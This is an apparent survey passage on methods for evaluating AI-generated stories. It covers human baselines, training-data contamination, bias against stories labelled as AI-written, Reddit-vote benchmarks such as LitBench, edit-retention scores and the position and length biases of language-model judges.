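Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe which features go along with readers' choices but don't show that those features caused the choices. They suggest experiments that change only one feature of a text at a time. Giving every version to both experts and general readers would also separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the dataset.

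### One story in place of many

Even among stories by the same kind of writer, the choice of reference can matter, because a prompt has many good stories and any one of them may be unusual. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) showed people a human story and two others for the same prompt, one by another person and one by a model, and asked which had the more similar plot. The participants picked the model's story 73% of the time. This part of the test had only 11 comparisons, but it suggests that a second human story could easily score lower than a model's for similarity to the reference.

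When each prompt has several human stories, a model story counts as worse only if it falls below all of them.

Researchers often damage human stories by shortening them before raters read them. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* cut both the human and the GPT-2 stories to under 150 words, ending on a full sentence. This makes the lengths equal but probably harms the human stories more. A writer with 700 words may use the first 150 to set up an ending that the raters never see, while a GPT-2 story that wasn't building toward anything loses little. When Xie and colleagues compared GPT-3 with complete human stories instead of shortened ones, its lead over people narrowed.

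Researchers can select human stories that are already short instead of cutting longer ones. Thennal and Hatzel took only forum stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They also required the two human stories for each prompt to have been posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second writer had little chance to be influenced by the first story. Filtering and some manual cleaning left 44 prompts. The human stories are complete and reasonably good, but they represent popular, very short posts rather than the forum as a whole.

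Researchers can also ask the human writers to match the length of the models' stories, or the reverse. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams suggested that their students write 250 to 1,200 words, based on the length of the models' stories. This is less drastic than expanding a model's story 20 times, although people then have to write at a length that suits the models.

### Effort and following the prompt

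Human stories also differ in how much work went into them. An author published in *The New Yorker* has usually had time to revise and help from an editor, and the magazine chose the story over many others. A forum user may write a reply in one short sitting. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid their writers $75 per passage and set no time limit, while the writers and raters in *A Confederacy of Models* were unpaid volunteers.

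Models usually get one attempt, but not always. A filter in Microsoft's Bing Chat kept deleting its stories about Reilly before they were finished, so Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams needed over 100 attempts to get five complete ones. They warn that the surviving stories may differ in quality from the deleted ones.

None of these studies had people write both a quick draft and a revised story for the same prompt, so they cannot show how much the writers' effort affects the result. A researcher could collect both versions fairly cheaply and compare the model's stories with each. This would be more informative than a comparison with a single human average, because it could show, for example, that the model's stories are better than people's quick drafts but worse than their revisions.

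Human writers also follow prompts less closely than models do, especially on a forum whose rules allow it. The forum stories that Xie and colleagues used scored well below GPT-3's for relevance. The pterodactyl stories suggest that this also happens outside forums. The students had studied the requirements, but they averaged 4.9 out of 10 for their command of the epic genre, compared with 8.1 for GPT-4.

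Researchers shouldn't ignore this difference, since following instructions is part of the task for a model. But a researcher who wants to know who writes better should score instruction-following separately from story quality. It also helps to give people and models the same instructions, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did, and as Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams did.

### Stories that models have seen or written

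A model may have trained on the human stories that researchers later use to test it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), for example, uses 25,000 highly rated stories from a curated version of WritingPrompts for training and another 200 for testing. This split is sensible within one project, but anyone who later tests the same model on other stories from the WritingPrompts forum may choose some that it has already seen.

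*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) checks several models for signs that they were trained on stories from WritingPrompts. The method looks at the 20% of a text's tokens to which a model gives the lowest probabilities. If even these have fairly high probabilities, the model may have been trained on the text, because a text it has never seen should contain more very unlikely tokens. For Platypus2-70B, one of the models tested, the method flagged only 0.80% of 1,000 WritingPrompts stories.

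That is reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence about current ones. A story can also influence a model in ways the method would not detect. Like perplexity, the method does not work on closed models.

Researchers can still check whether a closed model copies published stories. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a search for shared wording between model stories and the published human stories paired with them. The search flagged a pair if both stories shared a 13-token sequence and comparisons with mismatched stories did not explain the overlap. A second rule flagged longer, nearly identical passages. Together the rules flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.70%. The strongest cases involved often-reprinted works such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *Heart of Darkness*.

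A search like this needs only the texts, so researchers could apply it to any model, but it would miss a story that borrows a plot and changes the words. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams dealt with borrowing of both wording and plot by inventing a strange prompt and keeping it off the internet until the models had answered. The same prompt can't serve this purpose again, because they then published it along with all 65 stories.

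Recent forum stories carry the opposite risk, since a model may have written the "human" reference. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. The figure covers Reddit generally, and the share on r/WritingPrompts could be much higher or lower. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) reports interviews with Reddit moderators, including one from r/WritingPrompts who had built a bot to run new posts through AI detectors, though the moderators never put it into use. A moderator from the same forum found that a detection tool "was very bad with short comments".

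Detectors have improved, but only for some kinds of text. In the test by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages as AI and none of the human passages. It flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages. Screening forum stories with Pangram would probably catch somebody who pasted a prompt into ChatGPT, but not somebody who used a model trained on novels.

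Researchers therefore have to choose between two risks. Stories posted before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 were almost certainly written by people, but they have been available as training data for years. Newer stories are less likely to be in the training data but more likely to have been written by a model. Commissioning new stories largely avoids both problems if the writers work without AI, as the students in *A Confederacy of Models* had to. It costs more, which is one reason researchers keep using stories from the forum.

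### Telling readers who wrote the story

Readers may also judge the author instead of the text. To measure this, researchers show people identical stories and change only what they say about the author. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 such experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic.

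*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, published by Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, reports an average drop in ratings of 6.2%. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the drop. For a story rated 4 out of 5, the drop is about a quarter of a point, which is more than the difference in creativity that Tutone and colleagues found between people and current models.

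Labels can affect ratings even of qualities that should be fairly objective. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), raters who learned that ChatGPT had generated content for a story gave it lower scores for grammar, vocabulary, originality and emotional authenticity. The label cannot have changed the grammar, so at least part of the drop must come from the raters' attitudes.

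Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words each. They told some readers that the author was Claude, told others that it was a human writer called J. Taylor, and told the rest nothing about the author. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.52 with the AI label, 4.72 with the human label and 4.37 with no label.

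Stories labeled as AI-written scored about 4% lower than those labeled as human-written, which is close to the penalty that Raj and colleagues found. With 254 readers, the study was too small to detect a difference that small. However, a penalty for the AI label alone would not explain why unlabeled stories scored lowest. Todasco and Cesare also excluded 43 of their 300 participants because they could not remember the label, so the penalty might be even smaller among people who pay little attention to authorship.

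The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes when the label named J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it named Claude. Readers who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those who liked AI showed no such difference, so an average effect close to zero can hide differences between groups of readers.

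In an experiment with 654 participants, Abel found that labeling a story as AI-written lowered people's assessments of it but did not reduce the time they spent reading it or the amount they would pay to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who claimed to value human writing more.

In the experiment with the business students' synopses, as Marco and colleagues summarise it, telling students that AI had written a text lowered its ratings, but wrongly telling them that AI had written a human text raised that text's ratings. Perhaps the students expected less of a machine and were pleasantly surprised. Researchers therefore cannot cancel out the effect of a label by adding a fixed amount to a model's score.

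The usual way to prevent bias against AI writing is to hide who wrote each story, but experts can often guess. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT models' stories to AI. Experts who recognise a model's style may give the story a lower score because AI wrote it, as they might if it were labelled.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that the more clearly a detector identified a prompted model's passage as AI, the less the experts liked it. General readers showed a much weaker pattern. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the connection. The rest could come from faults that the researchers did not measure, or from experts marking a passage down because they recognised it as AI. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and most of the signs that a detector could use, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts changed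 their minds about fine-tuned models because the writing was better or because it was harder to recognise as AI.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking readers to rate a story before guessing whether a person or a machine wrote it, then comparing the ratings of readers who guessed differently about the same story. *Art or Artifice?* collected ratings and guesses in this order, but with only three experts per story. The comparison would still be imperfect, because readers may guess that a machine wrote a story just because they dislike it.

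## Votes and edits as evidence of quality

People leave evidence about stories when they read and write for their own purposes, without a researcher asking them to rate anything. Readers of r/WritingPrompts upvote the stories they like, and authors who ask a model for help keep some of its text and delete the rest. These people don't need instructions on how to use a rating scale, and there are far more of them than a researcher could pay. But their votes and edits aren't meant to measure quality, so researchers have to work out what they do measure.

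### From votes to pairs of stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses the forum's votes to test programs that judge stories. Each item is a pair of human-written stories for the same prompt, and a program is right if it prefers the one with more upvotes. The test has 2,480 pairs, made from 3,543 stories posted from 2023 onwards and averaging 550 words. A separate training set has 43,827 pairs made from 50,309 older stories.

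Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered their data. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because a few voters can create a small difference by chance. They also dropped stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens. In each pair, the winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own total, so a story needed at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10.

Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes. To counter this, the researchers kept a pair only if the later story had more upvotes. This filter may introduce another bias, because people who post later may have spent longer writing.

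In the pairs that remained, the winner was longer 65.25% of the time, so a program could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts. That strategy scores about 50% on the balanced pairs.

To test its filters, LitBench trained small scoring models on less carefully filtered data. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting order was right 65% of the time on the LitBench test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without balanced lengths, was right 70% of the time and strongly preferred longer stories. The test pairs had gone through the same filters as the full training set, so part of the benefit of filtering may come from making the training data resemble the test.

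### The Bradley–Terry model

Votes show which story in a pair won, but a useful scorer should be able to give a score to a single story. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. If stories A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a scorer gives story A 1.5 and story B 0.5. The difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73 that A wins. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won. In the second case, training makes a larger correction, raising B's score and lowering A's. Over thousands of pairs, the scorer learns to give higher scores to stories that resemble the winners.

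The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability as 1.5 and 0.5. The stories in each training pair also share a prompt, so training does not directly make scores comparable across prompts. A horror story that scores 1.5 may not be better than a comedy that scores 0.5 on another prompt.

The model also assumes that all stories fit on one scale. A 73% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 1 on that scale, so if A has a 73% chance against B, and B has a 73% chance against C, then A is 2 above C and must have an 88% chance against it. Votes from readers with different tastes may not follow this pattern. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues that fitted separate Bradley–Terry models to 115 people who had voted in an online comparison of language models. The correlation between a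 person's ranking and the pooled ranking averaged only 0.04. It was 0.43 for the same people under Elo, another rating method, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the fitting method. Even with a correlation of 0.43, a pooled score can easily misrepresent individual readers.

### How well programs predict the votes

Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of judge. One gives each story a Bradley–Terry score. The other, a generative judge, reads both stories and writes "A" or "B". They compared both kinds with models not trained on the votes.

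| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley–Terry scorer (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Best trained generative judge | 78% |
| Trained generative judge that reasons first | 72% |
| Best untrained judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models, untrained | 70–71% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, untrained | 58% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Training on votes made a small model better at this task than much larger models. The judges not trained on votes date from early 2025 or before, so the table does not show how well current models would do.

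The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. However, the judge that reasoned first had learned to do so from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time. Imitating a weaker judge, rather than reasoning itself, may have made its judgments worse.

The scorer's 78% accuracy is hard to judge because people did not take the same test. If a typical reader can pick the winner only 70% of the time, the scorer has learned a lot about what the forum likes, but if readers can do it 95% of the time, the scorer still has a good deal left to learn.

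### The check on newly generated stories

People wrote all the LitBench stories, but researchers mostly want to score stories by models. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the Bradley–Terry scorer to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers in the US and UK compared the two, with 10 to 13 workers per pair.

The 2025 version of *LitBench* reports that the workers chose the story the scorer rated highest 57% of the time and the one it rated lowest 41% of the time. The version published in 2026 gives 56.4% and 43.6%. With 400 to 520 judgments, the preference is probably real, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in the same check. But the preference is small, given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be about the easiest pair to tell apart.

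The 56% and the 78% are not directly comparable, because the 56% counts individual workers' choices, whereas each LitBench result pools the votes of many readers. The scorer may have agreed more often with the majority choice of the workers than with their individual choices. The model stories may also have been more alike than stories by different people.

Other tests suggest that the scorer's skill at predicting the forum's choices between human stories is not a general ability to recognise good writing. The 2026 version reports its accuracy on five sets of writing comparisons, mostly of text by models. It scored 66.8% on one set of imitations of authors' styles, but between 47% and 54% on the other four. One of those four came from *Art or Artifice?*, the study that compared *New Yorker* stories with stories by models. The scorer was right on 68 of its 144 pairs, slightly fewer than expected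 from guessing.

### What the votes reward

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. Winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. In one, a tyrant queen overcomes her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were confusing or had too many characters.

One prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a woman sings to thunderous applause, bows, and starts washing her hair, because she has been in the shower all along. In the losing one, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum. Voters apparently did not mind that the winning story switches between past and present tense from sentence to sentence.

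The researchers remark that some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but that these faults were not typical. Votes on this forum are therefore weak evidence about fluency and coherence. The filters are probably part of the reason, because a story that made no sense would rarely get the 10 upvotes needed to enter the data. A scorer trained on these pairs has had little chance to learn to penalise incoherence, such as hell turning into a young man halfway through a story, although early models often made this kind of mistake.

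For the 2026 version, Fein and colleagues also used a program to look for features that distinguished winners from losers. A simple model that used only these features picked the winner 61.2% of the time. Winning stories more often described the protagonist's thoughts and feelings, commented on their own storytelling, or had witty and darkly humorous dialogue. The strongest effect on the list was that stories lost more often when they stayed focused on a first-person narrator. Stories with long explanations of an invented world also lost more often.

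The researchers take this as a sign that the votes reflect writing quality. Some of the features seem to reflect one community's taste more than quality. Much admired fiction has a first-person narrator, and dark humour is not better than any other kind. The 2025 version notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so the votes reflect what those readers enjoy.

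Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of the forum's preference can be put into words. Language models proposed criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds up when read aloud or whether small tensions keep the reader going, and scored stories on them. The researchers measured how often the combined criteria ranked a successful story above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144. They estimated that more criteria would raise it only to 0.668.

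A model trained on the stories themselves reached 0.79. Part of its advantage came from signals unrelated to quality, such as clues to the time of day of posting. As Spangher and colleagues corrected for up to 70 of these signals, the score fell by 0.05, and they estimate that it would level off at about 0.73. That is still above the score for written criteria, so the votes seem to reflect a shared preference that the criteria miss. In several fields, including fiction, two people looked at texts that scored much higher with the trained model than with the criteria. They most often noticed clear writing, twists and novelty. A judge who reads only one story cannot know whether its twist is new to the forum.

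Some of the LitBench scorer's 78% accuracy may also come from signals like these. Its training data was controlled for length and posting order, but not for the dozens of other signals that Spangher and colleagues looked for.

### Luck and timing

Votes also depend on earlier votes. On Reddit, a story is a comment under the prompt, and the site can sort comments by score, so a story with a higher score is easier to find. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested the effect of early votes by giving randomly chosen new posts and comments one upvote or one downvote. Four days later, they subtracted their own vote and compared the scores with those of an untouched group.

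In an experiment across Reddit in 2013 and 2014, a single upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not clearly raise the average for comments. A single downvote lowered the final scores of comments by 37.4% on average. The winner in a LitBench pair needs a lead of only 25%, so one downvote in the first hour could decide which of two similar stories counts as better. The experiment covered 96,486 comments, but readers of r/WritingPrompts may be less easily influenced than Reddit users in general. Scores also vary widely around the average because a few comments get very high scores.

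Posting early also helps a story, beyond giving it more time to collect votes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) studied mental health forums on Reddit and simulated votes arriving evenly, with voters choosing at random among the comments already there. The earliest 30% of comments received more votes than the simulation predicted. LitBench guards against this advantage by requiring the later story to win, but a lucky or unlucky early vote can still affect the result. Such luck probably averages out over 43,827 training pairs, though it limits how accurately any program could predict individual results.

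### What researchers do with LitBench

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LitBench both to train and to test a judge that writes critiques. They trained it on LitBench's training pairs mixed with comparisons of code, mathematics and general answers, and used LitBench's test pairs as one of seven benchmarks. This is close to what LitBench was built for, but the judge's score on those test pairs still measures how often it agrees with forum voters.

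Some papers treat agreement with Reddit votes as evidence of writing quality. *UniCreative* (2026) uses LitBench to check a reward model, a scorer that guides another model's training. It describes LitBench's pairs as expert-annotated, although ordinary forum users cast the votes. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) evaluates creative writing by having a model predict, with a prompt from LitBench, which of two responses would get more upvotes on Reddit.

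*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* uses a judge trained on LitBench's pairs to score models that write stories. The researchers trained two small models to stop telling users what they want to hear, then compared the stories these models wrote with those of the original models. The judge preferred the new stories 88.2% of the time for Llama and 70.45% for Qwen.

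These win rates probably exaggerate the improvement. On another creative writing test, scored by a commercial model, Llama's score rose only from 40.20 to 41.99. A competing training method reached 42.56 on that test but won only 68.75% of its comparisons under the LitBench judge. When people compared model-written stories in the original LitBench check, they agreed with the scorer only slightly more than half the time, so an 88% win rate does not mean that readers would prefer 88% of the new stories.

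Scores can also be used to select training data. *Right in the Right Way* ranks forum stories by score and trains a story-writing model on the high-scoring ones. If voters favour twists, the model will presumably learn to use more of them, whether or not they suit the prompt.

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, of which about 6,000 came from readership figures on the Chinese site Douban. The more widely read story counted as the better one, although people usually decide to open a story before they know whether it is good. Most of the other pairs rested on assumptions, for instance that a human story is better than a version a model has altered. The reward model picked the preferred story out of four 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. In most test cases, four language models had chosen the preferred story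 and people had then checked the choice, so the test is only partly independent of models' judgments. The researchers also use the reward model to select the best of several generated stories.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) criticises LitBench's use of upvotes as a stand-in for quality and offers 1,800 human-labelled pairs in which both texts are grammatical and similar in length. Ordinary reward models were right on only 52.7% of these pairs. This suggests that reward models often judge by errors and length when the texts differ in them, which is a good reason for LitBench to balance length.

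### Text that authors keep

A vote applies to a finished story, but an author still writing one can judge whether a continuation is useful at that point, and knows far more about the story than a hired rater. *STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests continuations with such authors on Storium, a website where people write stories together as a game. One player narrates and the others each write for a character. The stories average more than 19,000 tokens, too long for a crowd worker to read before rating a paragraph.

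The researchers collected 5,743 of the site's stories and fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on about four-fifths of them. Authors could press a button to get a continuation of up to four sentences, then edit it however they liked before publishing. The score, called USER, is the share of the generated text that survives:

USER = words in matching passages / words generated

A program finds the matching passages by taking the longest run of words that the two versions share, then repeating the search on either side of it. It ignores matches consisting only of very common words such as "and". Suppose the model writes "The captain drew her sword and ran toward the gate" and the author publishes "The captain drew her pistol and walked toward the gate". "The captain drew her" and "toward the gate" match, but "and" on its own does not count, so the score is 7/10, or 70%.

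Real scores were much lower. Authors kept 15.6% of the text from top-k sampling and 9.9% from nucleus sampling, based on about 175 edits for each. They also rated the top-k text higher for relevance, fluency, coherence and how much they liked it.

With top-k sampling, the amount of text that authors kept had a correlation of 0.51 with their ratings of relevance. Its correlation with their ratings of fluency was only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Most of the continuations were fluent, so fluency had little effect on which ones authors could use. In interviews, nine of ten authors said that relevance most needed improvement. Four complained that the model made up facts or introduced new characters.

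Akoury and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate continuations by the same models, showing them the part of the story the model had seen. The workers gave top-k continuations an average relevance rating of 3.32, compared with 2.55 from the story authors. The workers hardly agreed with one another, and most had submitted their ratings too quickly to have read the context. Story authors have good reason to notice when a continuation does not fit, because they have to publish the result under their own character.

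How much text authors keep is still an imperfect measure of a suggestion's usefulness. An author may take an idea from a suggestion but rewrite every word, so the suggestion scores 0, or may leave a dull sentence in because it does no harm. Authors kept 29.5% of the proper nouns but only 13.5% of other words, and 63% of the names they kept were already in the story, so a model can raise its score by repeating the characters' names. A few people published the model's text unedited as a curiosity, and the researchers had to exclude their games. Collecting the edits was also slow, taking three months.

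### Choosing between two suggestions

In *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Clark and Smith (2021) combined editing with a direct comparison of two models. A writer begins a story with one sentence, and each model suggests the next. The writer picks one suggestion, edits it, adds it to the story and then writes another sentence. The story is finished after five rounds. Each choice compares the two models at the same point in the same story.

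The 105 Mechanical Turk workers chose GPT-2's suggestions over the fusion model's in 65.7% of 525 comparisons. GPT-2's share fell from 76% in the first round to 57% in the last. Its suggestions were much more repetitive, with a distinct-1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the fusion model and 0.72 for the writers' own sentences. Clark and Smith suggest that writers grew tired of the repetition, which a rater who saw only one suggestion would hardly notice. Writers also kept more of GPT-2's text, with a USER score of 71.8% compared with 60.7% for the fusion model.

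In a harder comparison, another 103 workers chose between top-k and nucleus sampling from the same GPT-2. They picked top-k 53.4% of the time but kept slightly more of the text when they picked nucleus sampling. Neither difference was statistically significant. A design that can distinguish GPT-2 from the fusion model may need many more stories to distinguish two similar models.

These writers kept over 60% of the suggestions they chose, while Storium's authors kept less than 16%. The comparison is not quite fair, because these writers had already rejected the worse of two suggestions. They also had less at stake, since they earned $2.50 for a short story they would probably never return to, whereas Storium's authors were continuing long stories with other players. A percentage of kept text is therefore of little use unless we know who did the editing and how much they cared about the story.

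## Language models as judges of stories

Collecting votes and edits from people can take months. A language model can score a story in seconds, so researchers now often use one instead of crowd workers or teachers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as a dominant approach to automatic evaluation, used to build leaderboards, control quality and train other models.

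To score a single story, the judge receives the writing prompt, the story and a rubric that describes the quality to rate and the scale. A program then extracts the number from the judge's written answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two stories for the same prompt and picks one. Many models favour the story in a particular position, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks story X with probability 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second. The average, 0.6, is a mild preference for X, but a researcher who always put X first would have reported a strong one.

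### Groups of stories and single stories

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave three certified English teachers and four language models the same stories, instructions and questions. Half of the 400 stories were written by people and came from WritingPrompts, and the other half were generated by a GPT-2 fine-tuned on that dataset. The four questions covered a story's grammar, how well its sentences fitted together, how enjoyable it was and its relevance to the prompt. Three of the models answered each question three times, to imitate three raters. ChatGPT answered each question once, because OpenAI limited the number of queries.

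The table shows how much higher each evaluator rated the human stories than GPT-2's, on a five-point scale.

| Evaluator | Grammar | Fit of sentences | Enjoyment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| text-curie-001 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| T0 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

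The two weakest models, T0 and text-curie-001, could hardly tell the groups apart. Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, rated the human stories higher on every question, but its gap for enjoyment was only about an eighth of the teachers'. ChatGPT's gaps were closer to the teachers', though its scores were much lower overall. It gave the human stories 2.44 for enjoyment, while the teachers gave them 3.78. It also tended to give low enjoyment scores to violent or impolite stories, which would make it a poor judge for horror prompts. Chiang and Lee attributed this tendency to its safety training.

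The agreement was much weaker for single stories. For the human-written stories, Kendall's tau between the teachers' average scores and text-davinci-003's was 0.14 for grammar, 0.19 for enjoyment, 0.38 for relevance and 0.18 for how well the sentences fit together. The results for GPT-2's stories were similar. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.14 means that the model and the teachers put 57% of pairs of stories in the same order, and a tau of 0.38 means 69%.

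Noise in the teachers' ratings does not seem to explain why the model matched them better on some qualities than on others. On the human-written stories, the teachers agreed most about grammar (an alpha of 0.33), where the model matched them worst, and least about relevance (0.05), where it matched them best. Perhaps some teachers were stricter than others about relevance, which lowers alpha without changing the order of the stories. For grammar, Chiang and Lee suspect that the model was applying a different standard, because the instructions never defined the term.

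As with the older automatic scores, averaging over many stories reduces random error. Suppose every story by system A deserves 3.5, every story by system B deserves 3, and the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Given one story from each system, the judge will score A's higher only about 64% of the time. With 200 stories from each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.1, so the judge will almost never rank the systems wrongly. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that consistently favor one system. If the judge overrates long stories and system B writes longer ones, B's average will stay too high however many stories are scored, and a larger test can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

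In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun and two colleagues had four models, including GPT-3.5, rate the 1,056 stories in HANNA, which people had already rated. The models ranked the systems that wrote the stories very much as people had, and better than older automatic scores did. Their ratings of individual stories correlated weakly to moderately with human ratings, even though the researchers pooled stories from all the systems, which made many of the comparisons easy.

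They also tried four sets of instructions. One asked only for a rating, and another also asked for an explanation. A third added the detailed guidelines the human raters used, and the fourth included a human-written story for reference. The guidelines did not reliably help. Crowd workers checked 100 of the explanations and found that the models often made claims without citing anything from the story to support them. A judge's explanation may therefore do little to show why a story got a particular rating.

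The researchers then had the judges rate 384 new stories by four models related to Llama, and concluded that such models write short stories at least as well as people. This use of the judges is less well supported, because ranking HANNA's weak systems correctly does not show that they can compare a good model with a person. Two of the four models, Beluga-13B and Mistral, were also among the judges.

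Language models can fail to judge stories as experts do even when the stories differ greatly in quality. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts passed the *New Yorker* stories on nearly three times as many tests as the best models' stories. Yet *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* notes that the model judges' assessments did not correlate positively with the experts'.

### Cost and repeatability

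Researchers use language models as judges mainly because they can afford to ask them many questions. Chhun and his colleagues released about 150,000 ratings and explanations from models, eight times the number of human ratings in HANNA. They paid crowd workers $0.20 to check each explanation. At that price, 150,000 human answers would cost $30,000, and researchers would still have to filter out people who had not read the stories.

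Model judges are also much more repeatable than crowd workers. In the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, crowd workers' average ratings of the same stories moved by a quarter of a point or more between days. EQ-Bench (2024), a website with several leaderboards for language models, published five runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an earlier version of its creative writing test, with scores of 82.7, 82.9, 83.4, 83.4 and 82.5. A five-point difference between two models on that test would be very unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

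Text-davinci-003 gave 68.5% of the human stories the same enjoyment score all three times, whereas the three teachers in the study by Chiang and Lee agreed on only 9.5%. These figures are not directly comparable, because asking one model three times is more like asking one teacher three times than asking three teachers. Repeatability also doesn't show that a model judges stories well, since a judge that always picked the longer story would be perfectly repeatable.

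Repeatability also depends on the judge staying available. When a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody can rerun the test, and scores from its replacement are not comparable with the old ones. The enjoyment scores that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 gave the human stories differed by more than a point and a half.

### Position and length

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, studied how training changes a judge's habits. They used two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Both families start from a base model, which is then trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and to prefer the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). OLMo-2 has one more stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

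The copy from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. It then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. Base models cannot follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini showed the model two stories followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response" and recorded the probabilities of A and B as the next token.

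Training made the judges more sensitive to position. When the models were asked which story was more creative, swapping the two stories changed the base models' probabilities by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.37 for the fully trained OLMo-2 and 0.21 for the fully trained Zephyr. Averaging over both orders cancels a fixed preference for one position, but a judge that answers "A" almost regardless of the stories will then score near 50% on every pair, which reveals little about which story is more creative.

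The effect of length depended on both the model and the question. When asked which story was more creative, the final Zephyr model favoured longer stories, and its fitted slope implies that a story twice as long would gain about 14 percentage points. When asked which story was better, Zephyr still favoured longer stories, but the final OLMo-2 model favoured shorter ones, and a story twice as long would lose about 11 points. OLMo-2 may have favoured shorter stories because the researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens. Some of the longest stopped mid-sentence, and a judge could reasonably mark them down for that.

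A judge can have good reason to prefer a longer text. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, attributes an answer's success to two factors, its desirability and the amount of information it contains. Desirability includes qualities such as consistency and does not depend on length, but the amount of information does. Subtracting the effect of length could therefore penalise a story for containing more information. Comparing stories of about equal length avoids this problem.

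### Asking for "creative" or "better"

Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could distinguish a story from nonsense before relying on its preferences. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often it chose the real story.

| Judge | Asked which is more creative | Asked which is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
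| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 40% | 98% |

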